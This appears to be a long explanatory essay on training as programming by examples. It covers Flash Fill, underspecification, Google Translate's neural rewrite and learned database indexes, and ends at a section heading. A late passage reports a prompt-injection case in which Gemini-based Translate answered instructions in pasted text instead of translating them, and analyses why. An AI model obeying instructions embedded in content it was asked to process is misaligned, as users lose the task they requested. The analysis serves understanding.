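# Training neural networks as programming by examples: the Software 2.0 view

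## The 2017 claim that training is a way of programming

For most software, a programmer works out what the computer should do in each situation and writes the instructions in a language such as Python or C++. To make a neural network, people instead collect examples of the behavior they want, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network reproduces those examples. In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, argued in his essay *Software 2.0* that training is a kind of programming and that it would take over much of what programmers had written by hand. He called hand-written programs Software 1.0 and trained ones Software 2.0.

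A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Each step multiplies numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed function. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. People choose the network's architecture, which fixes how many steps there are, how many numbers each step handles and what connects to what, while training sets the weights.

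A loss function measures how far a network's outputs are from the wanted ones, with zero for a perfect match. Training lowers this loss in small steps by gradient descent. Each step computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one backward pass through the network. After many thousands of steps over the training data, a network that began with random weights can label photographs.

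### Programming by examples in a spreadsheet

The idea of specifying a program by its inputs and outputs predates the essay and does not require a neural network. Computer scientists call this programming by examples. A person gives some inputs with the outputs they should produce, and a search procedure looks for a program that turns those inputs into those outputs. Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel 2013, as a first mass-market product of this kind. The user types the wanted result beside one or two cells, and Excel fills in the rest of the column.

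The method behind it came from Excel help forums. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, found that people who could not program mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. An expert would reply with a formula, the user would post a row where it failed, and the exchange could go on for days. Gulwani's search procedure takes over the expert's role.

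*Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) illustrates programming by examples with a column of phone numbers in mixed formats, such as "(425)-706-7709", "510.220.5586" and "235 7654". The user wants all of them in the form 425-706-7709, with 425 added where the area code is missing. A short program that anyone can read and check does this. If a cell contains at least three runs of digits, the program joins the first three with hyphens. Otherwise, it puts "425-" before the first two, joined with a hyphen.

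Finding the program is harder than reading it, because many other programs fit the same examples. For example, to extract "706" from "425-706-7709", a program could take the second number in the cell, the second-to-last block of letters and digits, or whatever is between the first and last hyphens. All of these give "706" here but can give different results on other cells. For a version of the tool that also looks things up in tables, Gulwani and his co-authors found that there were typically about 10²⁰ programs consistent with a user's examples. The tool stores the set of programs that fit each example in compressed form, intersects these sets, and ranks the programs that remain. Shorter and more general programs rank higher, while a program that counts a fixed number of characters from the edge of the cell ranks low. The ranking follows Occam's razor, the rule of thumb that the simplest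 explanation is usually the right one, though Gulwani admits that some of the ranking choices are subjective.

Errors are easy to fix. If the remaining programs give different outputs for a cell, the tool highlights it. The user corrects the cell, the correction is added to the examples, and the search reruns in a fraction of a second. On more than a hundred tasks, the tool never needed more than four rounds or ten examples.

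One of Gulwani's cases shows what can still go wrong. His colleague Ben Zorn had a list of web addresses with their page hits, and wanted the hits for pages in a folder named "pictures". In a few rows, he copied the hit count if the address contained "pictures" and entered zero if it didn't. The tool filled in the rest correctly, but its program checked whether each address contained at least six slashes instead of looking for the word "pictures". This gave the right results because every pictures address in that list had six slashes and no other address did. A photograph one level up, directly in the pictures folder, would have counted as zero, and a research paper one folder deeper than usual would have counted as a picture. Gulwani discovered this because he could read the program.

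Zorn's total was still right because a spreadsheet has a finite number of rows and the user has them all. As Gulwani points out, the search does not have to narrow the candidates down to a single program, as long as the remaining ones agree on the cells in the sheet. Most neural networks, however, are used on inputs that nobody has seen yet.

### What three examples leave open

The same gap is easier to measure with numbers. Suppose the examples are 1→1, 2→4 and 3→9. The obvious program squares its input. But so does every program of the form

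x² + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

on those three inputs, whatever the number k, because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At 4 the term is 3 · 2 · 1 · k, and the output is 16 + 6k.

| k | Outputs at 1, 2, 3 | At 2.5 | At 4 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 9 | 6.25 | 16 | 100 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 9 | 5.875 | 22 | 604 |
| −2 | 1, 4, 9 | 7 | 4 | −908 |

Every row has zero loss. A fourth example, 4→16, would rule out every k except zero, but a new family of functions with the extra factor (x − 4) would fit all four examples and disagree at 5. More examples move the disagreement to larger inputs but do not end it. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

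Engineers usually guard against bad programs by keeping some examples out of training and testing the finished network on them. The column for 2.5 shows the weakness of this test. Within the range of the training data, the three programs never differ by more than about 1.2, so they might all pass a test on held-out examples from that range, even though they differ by hundreds at 10.

In practice, the architecture and the training method together determine which program training produces. Their tendency to arrive at some programs rather than others that fit the examples equally well is called inductive bias. For example, if the architecture allows only programs of the form a·x², with one weight, a, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors, then the loss on the three examples is 98(a − 1)². At a starting value of a = 0.5, the loss is 24.5 and its slope is −98. Subtracting 0.005 times the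 slope from a brings it to 0.99 and the loss to about 0.01. Further steps bring a closer to 1, where the program must output 16 for an input of 4. If the architecture allows only straight lines instead, the best fit misses all three examples slightly and outputs 12.67 for an input of 4.

A full cubic, c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³, allows every value of k. If all four weights start at zero, gradient descent with small enough steps reaches a perfect fit whose output at 4 is about 16.19. If c₁ starts at 1 and the rest at zero, it reaches another perfect fit, whose output at 4 is about 16.53. The results differ because changing k does not change the loss, so the slope in that direction is zero and gradient descent never moves that way. The component of the starting weights in that direction therefore stays the same throughout training. No example supports either output over 16.

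What a trained network does outside the range of its examples can depend on technical details of its architecture. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that the outputs became nearly straight lines almost immediately beyond the training range, where a linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation. The networks therefore missed quadratic functions, cosines and square roots outside the data, however well they matched them inside. The formal proof covers only an idealized two-layer network of infinite width, but the experiments gave the same result across different depths, widths and training settings. When Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a squaring function, a two-layer network continued a quadratic correctly, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

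More data does help inside the training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with small ReLU networks, whose output is always a chain of straight segments. When they increased the training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mostly improved where the bends were placed. The output was still made of straight segments, and beyond the last bend the outermost segment continues in a straight line forever.

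None of this explains why large networks so often do well on new inputs of a familiar kind. According to the survey *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the proposed explanations all rely on the idea that training favors the simpler models among the many that fit the data perfectly. This resembles Flash Fill's ranking, but Gulwani wrote his ranking down and could change it, whereas a network's bias follows from its design and training. That bias suits some problems better than others. The survey cites an argument that the bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for learning from tables of data. It also warns that the appeal to Occam's razor hides a change in what simplicity means. In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of whole classes of models, and a proof connects it to performance on new data.

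### Source, compiler and binary

Karpathy's essay imagines a space in which every possible program is a point. Someone writing Software 1.0 picks out one point by hand, while someone making Software 2.0 states a goal, such as "match this dataset" or "win at Go", writes a rough skeleton, and lets computers search for a program that works. The skeleton is the network's architecture, which determines the part of the space to search. That part is continuous, meaning that a slightly different set of weights is a slightly different program, so gradient descent can search it in small steps. It can't search ordinary code this way, because changing one character of a C++ program usually breaks it.

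The best-known passage compares training with compiling. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. In Software 2.0, Karpathy wrote, the source code most often consists of the dataset and the architecture. Training compiles the dataset into the binary, which is the finished network with its weights filled in. He thought architectures and training systems were becoming standard parts, so most of the programming work would be collecting, cleaning and labeling data. Teams would split into many labelers, who edit the dataset, and a few conventional programmers, who maintain the tools. When the network failed on a rare case, the team would add labeled examples of that case and train again instead of writing code.

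This passage seems to be a later addition. ab2005 (2017), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied large parts of the essay on 2 December 2017, and those parts don't include the comparison. A fuller early text, in an undated repost of Karpathy's *Software 2.0*, only remarks in passing that conventional code is still necessary to "compile" the new kind (the quotation marks are in the text). In these early copies, people specify "constraints" on a program's behavior, whereas in the current text they specify a goal. The early text also includes written text among the areas where networks beat human programmers, while the current one lists only images, video, sound and speech.

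The comparison also leaves something out. Karpathy mentioned the evaluation criterion several times and described Software 2.0 as code that optimization writes based on it, but he did not list it as part of the source, alongside the dataset and the architecture. Later retellings, including his own, add the loss function or something like it. In 2026 he described this kind of programming as arranging datasets, objectives and architectures. The addition matters because changing the criterion produces a different program from the same data and architecture, so whoever sets the criterion is programming too.

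Even with the loss function included, the comparison with source code is inexact, because a dataset settles only what the program should do on the examples. The definition of a conventional language settles, with some notorious exceptions, what source code does on every input, and a compiler that changed this would be faulty. The cubic above was fitted with the same dataset, architecture and loss function each time, but it gave 16.19 or 16.53 depending on the starting point, which Karpathy did not list as part of the source.

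### What Karpathy promised and what he conceded

The benefits the essay describes are mostly engineering ones. A typical network consists almost entirely of two operations, matrix multiplication and setting negative numbers to zero, so it is simple to move between kinds of computer and to build into a chip. Each pass through the network takes the same amount of arithmetic and memory, so there are no accidental infinite loops or memory leaks. A language model makes a new pass for each piece of its answer, so a long answer still takes longer than a short one.

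Karpathy also claimed that correctness is easier to guarantee because neural networks use a small set of operations. This is true of the operations themselves, but a proof that a chip multiplies matrices correctly is no evidence that the network running on it translates French correctly.

His favorite advantage seems to have been flexibility. To make a large C++ program twice as fast, even if it works slightly worse, a team may have to redesign it. With a network, they can remove half the channels, the parallel streams of numbers inside it, and retrain it to get a network that runs twice as fast and works a bit worse. He wrote that the speed "exactly" doubles. Halving the channels in two neighboring layers actually cuts the multiplications between them to about a quarter, but his point about flexibility still holds. With more data or computing power, the team can add channels and retrain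 to improve the results. Separately trained networks can also be joined and trained further as one, so that each adapts to the other, which modules of ordinary code do not do by themselves. He thought the main benefit was that in many valuable areas the result is better than anything a person could write, citing image and speech recognition, machine translation, the game of Go and database indexes.

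In a much shorter section on limitations, Karpathy conceded that the finished networks work well but that it is very hard to tell how. In many fields, he wrote, people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they do not. Networks can also fail in embarrassing ways, or fail silently, for instance by absorbing biases from training data too large for anyone to inspect. He also mentioned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong.

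Choosing between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate model that they don't involves more than comparing the two figures. Both presumably come from tests on familiar kinds of examples. With the model they understand, people have some chance of predicting where it will fail and guessing what will happen when the inputs change. They know little about the other model except that it got 1% of the test examples wrong. This is hardly a concern for sorting holiday photographs, but it might be for steering a car.

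### Early doubts and small steps

Replies came within weeks. One of them, *Data ex machina* (Boykis, 2017), divides building a network into six steps: collecting data, cleaning it, selecting features, designing the network, training it and evaluating the result. Boykis argues that the computer can take over only the design and training, and that people must do the rest, much of which requires ordinary code. On a project Boykis had worked on, a change of database left the analysts unable to query their own data for a long time. Boykis concluded from this that data, code and human judgment all have to be in place. Another question was how to repair a network that fails to tell a red traffic light from a green one when nobody understands why.

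Part of the list is out of date, because deep networks find most of their own features in images and sound, which was one of Karpathy's examples of the shift. The objection about labor holds up better. Karpathy partly agreed with it, since he expected data work to become most of programming. The disagreement is over what counts as a saving. A program with 500 lines of code and a million labeled pictures may take less work to produce than one with 500,000 lines of code, but line counts alone are not enough to tell.

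*The road to Software 2.0*, published by the technology publisher O'Reilly in 2019, two years after the essay, reported that companies were taking the first steps toward adoption, but "only small steps". Most firms lacked people who knew how to train models, build data pipelines and run the results in production, and the firms that did this systematically were already advanced in AI. Companies also had trouble finding suitable uses and data. Tools for building models without writing code had begun to appear, but labeling and cleaning data had "stubbornly resisted automation", a remark O'Reilly took from the researcher Chris Ré. In medicine and law, where people have to give reasons for decisions, it was hard to persuade them to use software that nobody can explain. The article is an informed impression and doesn't count companies or projects, but it fits Boykis's prediction about where the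 work would stay.

O'Reilly called AutoPandas, a research tool that generates a program from given inputs and outputs, an exciting step toward Software 2.0. If AutoPandas generates ordinary code, as the word "program" suggests, it belongs with the spreadsheet feature Flash Fill more than with Karpathy's networks. In both approaches a person states the task by giving examples, but only the Flash Fill approach produces code that the person can read.

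### From examples to checks

Karpathy has since revised the scheme twice. The early version of the essay ended with a joke that Software 3.0 would be up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what people can. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he instead used the name for programming large language models with prompts. He argued that these models had made networks programmable. Earlier networks each did one fixed job, but a language model takes instructions in English, so, he said, the prompt is now the program. His example was sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a text is favorable or unfavorable. A programmer can write Python code for it, train a network on labeled texts, or show a language model a few labeled texts in a prompt and ask about the next one.

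That third way is also programming by examples, but it doesn't change the weights. The older questions still apply to the language model that carries out the prompt, because it is itself a trained network. Karpathy advised students to become fluent in all three kinds of programming, and did not claim that the new one replaces the other two.

The other revision is about which tasks training can take over. The 2017 rule was that collecting the data, or recognizing good behavior, is often easier than writing the program. *Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) makes this more precise. While conventional software easily automates what people can specify, trained software easily automates what they can verify. A task suits training if a network can practice it. The network must be able to start each attempt from scratch and make many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to give each attempt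 a reward, a score that training raises. Mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests both qualify. For other tasks, Karpathy saw only weaker means such as imitation, or the hope that ability spreads from the tasks the network did practice.

In a 2025 review, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted that December, Karpathy described training on automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage in building language models. A person supplies a checker instead of the right output for each example, so nobody needs to know the right output in advance. The current text of the Software 2.0 essay already contains an early form of this idea, in a sentence about settings where the program is not obvious but its performance can be measured repeatedly.

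That widens what training can reach, but it does not close the gap from the squaring example. All the programs that pass a set of tests get the same score, just as every value of k gave zero loss. When the tests are incomplete, as they usually are, some of those programs pass for reasons the test writer would not accept, and Zorn's slash-counter would have been one of them.

By the spring of 2026 Karpathy thought that verifiability explained only part of the pattern. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), a write-up of his public conversation with the investor Stephanie Zhan, adds that a model's strengths also depend on what its developers chose to train it on. He suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4 may have improved at chess because its training data included more chess games, rather than because it had become more intelligent in general. Models that did well at mathematics and code could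 still give silly answers to everyday questions. For example, a leading model might recommend walking to a car wash 50 meters away because it was so close, even though the user wanted to wash the car. The summary, which a language model drafted and Karpathy read through before posting, advises people whose task lies outside the well-trained areas to consider better context, tools or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset). It is less confident than the 2017 claim, since it treats working outside the training data as a normal part of using these programs, and users have to find out by trying how a model behaves there.

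### Four questions for any trained program

Whether training should be called programming depends on what people get from it, which varies from case to case. We can distinguish the cases by asking four questions and comparing the answers, using Flash Fill as the standard.

One of Gulwani's colleagues had to turn a list of more than 200 countries and their dialing codes into lines of code. He expected it to take an hour, but with the tool it took less than a minute. An estimate of the human work saved by training a neural network also has to count the work of labeling and cleaning the data and writing the conventional code around the network.

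People fix a fault in a spreadsheet by correcting a cell. For a neural network, Karpathy's answer was to add examples of the failure and retrain. The engineer Pete Warden predicted that such programs would be easier to maintain than conventional ones. After retraining, developers should check whether the fix holds and whether it changed any other behavior.

Gulwani read his synthesized program and found that it counted slashes. A network's weights can also be inspected, but there may be billions of them, so it is hard to work out what the network does by reading them.

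The last question is how the program behaves on inputs unlike its training data. A high score on a held-out test does not answer this, because the held-out examples are of the same kind as the training examples, just as checking the table at 2.5 does not show whether it is right at 10.

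## Google Translate, rewritten from 500,000 lines of code to 500

Karpathy's essay listed machine translation among the fields moving to Software 2.0. Jeff Dean, who headed the Google Brain research group, put Google Translate's original system at about 500,000 lines of code and its neural replacement at 500. Clark reported these figures second-hand in *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI. He got them from Paige Bailey, who had attended a talk by Dean.

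### From phrases to next words

Google Translate started in 2006 with phrase-based translation. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) explains that such a system splits a sentence into words and short phrases and translates them largely independently. It looks up each phrase in a table of possible translations and their probabilities, which a program compiled from texts that exist in both languages. A separate component, the language model, scores how natural each combination sounds in the target language, and a search procedure looks for the arrangement with the best total score.

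The older system also learned from examples, so its 500,000 lines of code were not all handwritten grammar rules. "Because we feed it billions of words, it learns billions of rules," Google's Franz Och said in Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). Dean (2026) recalled that the system's first language model, which judged each word by the four before it, had trained on trillions of words.

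Much of the old system's code probably connected its trained parts. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, described that system as many individual pieces that engineers had optimized somewhat independently. Dean argued, according to a paraphrase in High Scalability's *Machine Learning Driven Programming*, that many complicated subsystems usually need a lot of complicated code to connect them, and that one trained system can replace all of it. The 500,000-to-500 comparison is therefore between two systems that learned from data, which makes it weaker evidence for Karpathy's view than a comparison with hand-written translation rules would be.

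*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the replacement. The network's encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder produces the translation one word at a time. At each step, a component called attention determines how much each part of the source sentence counts. The system handles rare words by splitting them into fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000, so "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud".

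The training examples are pairs of sentences, a source X and a human translation with the words y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The network computes the probability of the whole translation, Y, by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) × …

The loss is minus the logarithm of this product. If the network gives the three words of a correct translation probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. Raising the first probability to 0.7 lowers the loss to about 0.69. Training lowers the loss in this way over millions of pairs, with the network predicting each word from the source sentence and the correct words so far.

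This loss doesn't require a translation to be complete. Each extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so a search for the most probable translation tends to favor short ones. Wu and colleagues corrected this with two handwritten formulas, one that adjusts for length and another that penalizes a translation if some source words received little attention. On a set of English–French sentences, the formulas raised the BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation.

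Wu and colleagues also tried training the network directly on a score similar to BLEU. With eight English–French networks combined, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating from human judges went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a six-point scale. The ratings covered only 500 sentences, too few to show a small change in quality. They left this step out of their experiments on Google's own data because they doubted that it improved the translations.

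### What the human raters measured

For the main test, Wu and colleagues took 500 sentences per language pair from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages saw translations by the old system, the new system and a human translator side by side, and scored them from 0 to 6. Scientific American reported that the test was blind. A 0 meant complete nonsense, a 2 meant that significant parts of the meaning were missing, a 4 meant that most of the meaning was there but the grammar might have mistakes, and a 6 meant a perfect translation.

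| Direction | Old system | Neural system | Human translator | Gap to human closed | Gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
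| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

The paper's main claim is that the new system reduced translation errors by about 60%. The percentages measure how much of the gap in scores between the old system and human translators the new system closed, not the number of errors. The last column uses the gap between the old system and a perfect score of 6 instead, and the new system closed 25% to 49% of it. Neither baseline is clearly right, since the human translators scored only 4.6 to 5.5, and Wu and colleagues suspected that the raters did not always fully understand the sentences.

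Lewis-Kraus (2016), in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, reports that the improvement from the neural system roughly equaled everything the old system had gained over its lifetime. According to Schuster's slides, the launch was expected to take three years and took 13.5 months. Lewis-Kraus says it took nine months, perhaps counting from a later start, and describes a team that grew from one or two people to more than a hundred.

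### What the 500 lines leave out

Most of the year's work by a hundred people must have gone into things other than writing 500 lines. Clark warned that the short program probably relied on Google's supporting infrastructure, which has billions of lines of code. The most direct dependency was TensorFlow, Google's library for building and training neural networks. It computes the slopes that gradient descent needs and distributes the work over many machines. According to Google, more than 570 people made over 10,000 changes to it in 2016.

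Whether to include TensorFlow depends on what the count is for. Thousands of other projects use it, and the figure for the old system presumably left out its compilers and storage systems. Leaving out shared tools is reasonable when estimating the effort of building one more product at Google. A company starting from nothing in 2015 would have had to write its own version of TensorFlow until November, when Google released it for download.

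The parallel text is harder to ignore, because in Karpathy's scheme it is the source code. Wu and colleagues used public collections of 36 million English–French sentence pairs and 5 million English–German pairs. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger. Schuster said that a typical training run used about 300 million pairs, which for English to French was only 15% of what was available. That implies a total of about two billion pairs.

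People had translated those sentences, and producing two billion pairs took far more labor than writing 500,000 lines of code. But most of them were presumably translating for other reasons. The public collections that researchers use contain texts such as European Union laws, medicines documents, software menus and film subtitles, all of which somebody needed in two languages anyway. Google had to find, match and clean the pairs, but it didn't have to pay for the translations, and much of the saving here depends on that. A company that wants to train a network on something people don't already write down in pairs has to commission the examples.

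Training on the public English–French data took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 graphics processors, or nearly 14,000 processor-hours for one language direction. According to Schuster, an early version of the trained network took ten seconds to translate a sentence, and better algorithms and Google's custom chips, the TPUs, cut that to 0.2 seconds within two months. Dean credits the chips with making the launch feasible for hundreds of millions of users.

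Google Translate also supports Karpathy's point about building neural networks into chips, which Dean (2022) makes too in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*. The TPU did most of the multiplications with 8-bit integers and lost no translation quality. Building a chip for 500,000 lines of assorted code would be much harder.

The network was also easier to extend. Schuster's team found that a single network could handle several languages if they put a marker for the target language in front of each source sentence, without otherwise changing the architecture. By August 2017 Google had moved 97 languages to neural translation. *Deep Learning is Eating Software* (Warden, 2017) generalizes from cases like this. Warden, who worked at Google and used translation as an example, argued that the developer becomes "a curator of training data and an analyst of results" and that one model is far easier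 to improve than many interconnected modules. In his view this involved no real loss of control, since nobody fully understood the large old systems either.

Schuster's list of remaining faults makes that last point doubtful. The network turned "5 days ago" into the Korean for "6 days ago". Given "xxx", it produced the Chinese for "Oxford dictionary". Many translated news sentences began with "Reuters", presumably because some training pairs had the agency's name on one side only. An engineer with the old system could look up which phrase in the table had produced a wrong word, but with the neural system would have to search for the cause in the weights and hundreds of millions of sentence pairs. Karpathy recommended cleaning the data and retraining, and Schuster listed data cleaning among the boring but necessary improvements.

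The project saved work. A team produced a better translator in just over a year and could then extend it to dozens of languages with the same design. The thousand-to-one ratio, however, compares only the amount of code in the translator itself. Nobody seems to have published the number of hours people spent on each system, including work on data, which would show how much labor the change saved overall.

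### Text from another domain

The raters scored ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and the news, which were probably well represented in Google's data. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested how well systems translate text unlike their training data. They trained German-to-English systems, each on one of five kinds of text, such as law or film subtitles, and tested every system on all five. The table gives each system's BLEU score on its own kind of text and its average score on the other four.

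| Trained on | Neural, same kind | Phrase-based, same kind | Neural, other kinds | Phrase-based, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 | 34.4 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Medical | 39.4 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| IT | 42.1 | 39.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Koran | 15.9 | 18.8 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Subtitles | 25.9 | 22.1 | 8.6 | 12.4 |

The two methods scored about the same on the kind of text they were trained on, averaging 30.9 for the neural systems and 31.7 for the phrase-based ones. Both did much worse on other kinds, but the neural systems fell further, to an average of 3.9 against 6.8, and scored lower in 17 of the 20 combinations. A held-out test within one domain would have shown almost no difference between the methods, as with the squaring programs.

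The two methods also failed in different ways. One test sentence was the German for "Look around you." The phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless. The neural system trained on software text produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." Both are good English, so a reader who knows no German could not tell they were wrong.

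Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often this happened. They trained both kinds of system on medical text, using a newer neural architecture, and tested them on the other four domains. The average scores were now nearly equal, at 11.7 for the neural system and 11.8 for the phrase-based one. One of the researchers then rated 100 sentences from each domain separately for meaning and fluency, without knowing which system had produced each translation. Outside the medical domain, 35% of the neural translations were at least partly fluent but had the wrong meaning, compared with 4% of the phrase-based ones. For example, the neural system translated a film line meaning "But be subtle about it" as a statement about drugs in patients with kidney disease.

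Müller and colleagues describe the older, phrase-based systems as mostly adequate but not fluent. By their own count, however, 57% of the phrase-based translations outside the medical domain failed to convey the meaning, compared with 84% of the neural ones. The phrase-based errors were also easier to notice.

Their explanation is based on the next-word loss. A neural translator is a language model for English that also takes a German sentence into account. Unlike a phrase-based system, it has no explicit mechanism that makes it cover the whole source sentence. If the German sentence is unlike anything in the training data, the decoder can effectively ignore it and continue with English that was common in that data. Müller and colleagues attributed the problem partly to the network's inductive bias and partly to the lack of data. Their most successful remedy, training the network to reconstruct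 the source sentence from its own translation, reduced the share of fluent but wrong translations only from 35% to 29%.

Adding the missing kind of text worked much better. In Koehn and Knowles's experiment, the neural system trained on law scored 2.8 on subtitles, while one trained on all five kinds of text scored 26.4. This is again the repair Karpathy recommended, but someone has to know which kind of text is missing and have enough of it. In a separate English–Spanish test with 0.4 million words of training text, a neural system scored 1.6 and a phrase-based one scored 16.4. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one only at around 15 million words, and many languages have less training text than that.

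Networks sometimes succeed on tasks that their training examples did not cover. Schuster reports that a network trained on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish pairs could translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish, with a BLEU score of 23.0, although its training data had no examples of that combination. Nobody had specified this ability, just as nobody had specified the sentence about kidney disease.

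### When the translator answers

These results are now historical, because the networks in the two domain experiments were small and trained on a single kind of text, whereas today's large language models have trained on so much text that few subjects are new to them. In November 2025 the Google Translate app began to offer two modes, "Advanced" and "Fast". 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for 'Advanced' or 'Fast' translations* notes that "Advanced" was the default. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* notes that "Advanced" used Gemini, Google's large language model, at first only between English and French or Spanish.

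On 12 December Google extended Gemini translation to nearly 20 languages paired with English, starting in the United States and India. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, cites Gemini's leading results on WMT 2025, a standard machine-translation benchmark. Yao gives the example of the idiom "stole my thunder", which would make no sense in Spanish if translated word for word. Gemini gives a natural equivalent, "me robó todo el protagonismo". It can do this because it has learned far more about language than translated sentence pairs contain.

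In February 2026 users discovered that, as a side effect, the Advanced mode sometimes replied to certain questions or instructions in pasted text instead of translating them. It answered simple factual questions and described itself as a large language model. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that this happened only with some languages and not in the older Classic mode. Google had not commented.

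The behavior was inconsistent. *prompt injection in google translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes repeating most of the original users' tests successfully on 7 February, but one question got an answer only about half the time. Several readers who tried the same thing got ordinary translations. One of them got an answer in a desktop browser but not when the browser identified itself as a phone, and suggested that Google was serving different translators to different devices.

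According to the post, the model can't reliably tell text it should translate from instructions it should follow, because it has to interpret both. Google hasn't explained how it adapted Gemini for translation, so this is partly a guess. Training on example translations might not prevent the problem, because the examples include plenty of questions, each paired with its translation, but few requests addressed to the translator. A program that translates everything would give the same output on almost every example as one that translates everything except requests to itself, so the two would have almost the same loss.

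The 2016 network was trained only on translations, so its errors tended to be fragments of other translations, such as the stray "Reuters". A large language model has also learned to answer questions and follow instructions, and it can do these instead of translating where the translation examples leave the task open. A human translator hardly needs to be told to translate a question rather than answer it, but neither the sentence pairs nor the next-word loss specifies that rule. They also didn't specify that a translation should be complete, so Wu and colleagues had to add that requirement by hand.

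## Database indexes learned from the data they index

The index, the part of a database that finds records, is one of the examples in Karpathy's essay. A translation with a small mistake is often still useful, but no bank could accept a database that lost one account in a thousand. Indexes also test his view differently from translation because each lookup has one right answer, which a program can check.

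Suppose a shop keeps a million orders in memory, sorted by order number, which is the key. A program can find an order by binary search, which looks at the middle order, discards the half that can't contain the wanted one, and repeats. This takes about 20 comparisons, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

The standard index for sorted data is the B-tree, a tree of small pages. Each page lists perhaps 100 keys that divide the data into sections, and points to the next page to read for each section. With 100 million records, the first page narrows the search to a million, the second to 10,000, the third to 100 and the last to one. Because the records stay in order, the database can also fetch a whole range, such as all orders from last week.

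B-trees make no assumptions about the keys, which is sometimes wasteful. If the keys are all the whole numbers from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000, subtracting 1,000,000 from a key gives its position, and no tree is needed. Real keys are rarely this regular, but many follow some pattern. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues proposed training a model to learn that pattern. They pointed out that a B-tree already acts as a model, since it takes a key and predicts roughly where the record is.

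### An estimate and a search

The training examples are the stored keys, each with its position in the sorted array. Nobody has to label them, because sorting the keys supplies the positions. The model learns what share of the stored keys are no larger than a given key, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function. If the share is F(key) and there are N keys, then

position ≈ F(key) × N

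For example, if 63.7% of a million keys are no larger than the wanted one, it is at about position 637,000.

After training, ordinary code runs the model on every stored key and records its largest errors. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than 200 places. To look up a key, the program computes the estimate, say 637,412, and then does a binary search between 637,212 and 637,612. Searching these 401 slots takes about 9 comparisons instead of 20, since 2⁹ is 512. If the key is stored, it must be in one of those slots, because the error check covered every stored key. With a worse model, whose error could reach 5,000 places, the program would have to search 10,001 slots, which would take about 14 comparisons, but it would still find the same record.

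The recorded error covers only stored keys, but a search may be for a key that is not stored. For example, a request for all orders from 5 May onward may start at a moment when nobody ordered anything. If the model's estimates always rise with the key, the search still works. If they sometimes fall as the key rises, the answer may lie outside the window, so the program widens the window whenever the search ends at its edge.

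The index has a great advantage over the translator because, until the data change, the model only has to locate keys that were in its training data, much as Zorn's spreadsheet program only had to be right on the rows he had. The whole aim is therefore to fit the examples closely, whereas engineers normally worry that a model that fits its examples too closely will do badly on new ones.

### A slow network and thousands of straight lines

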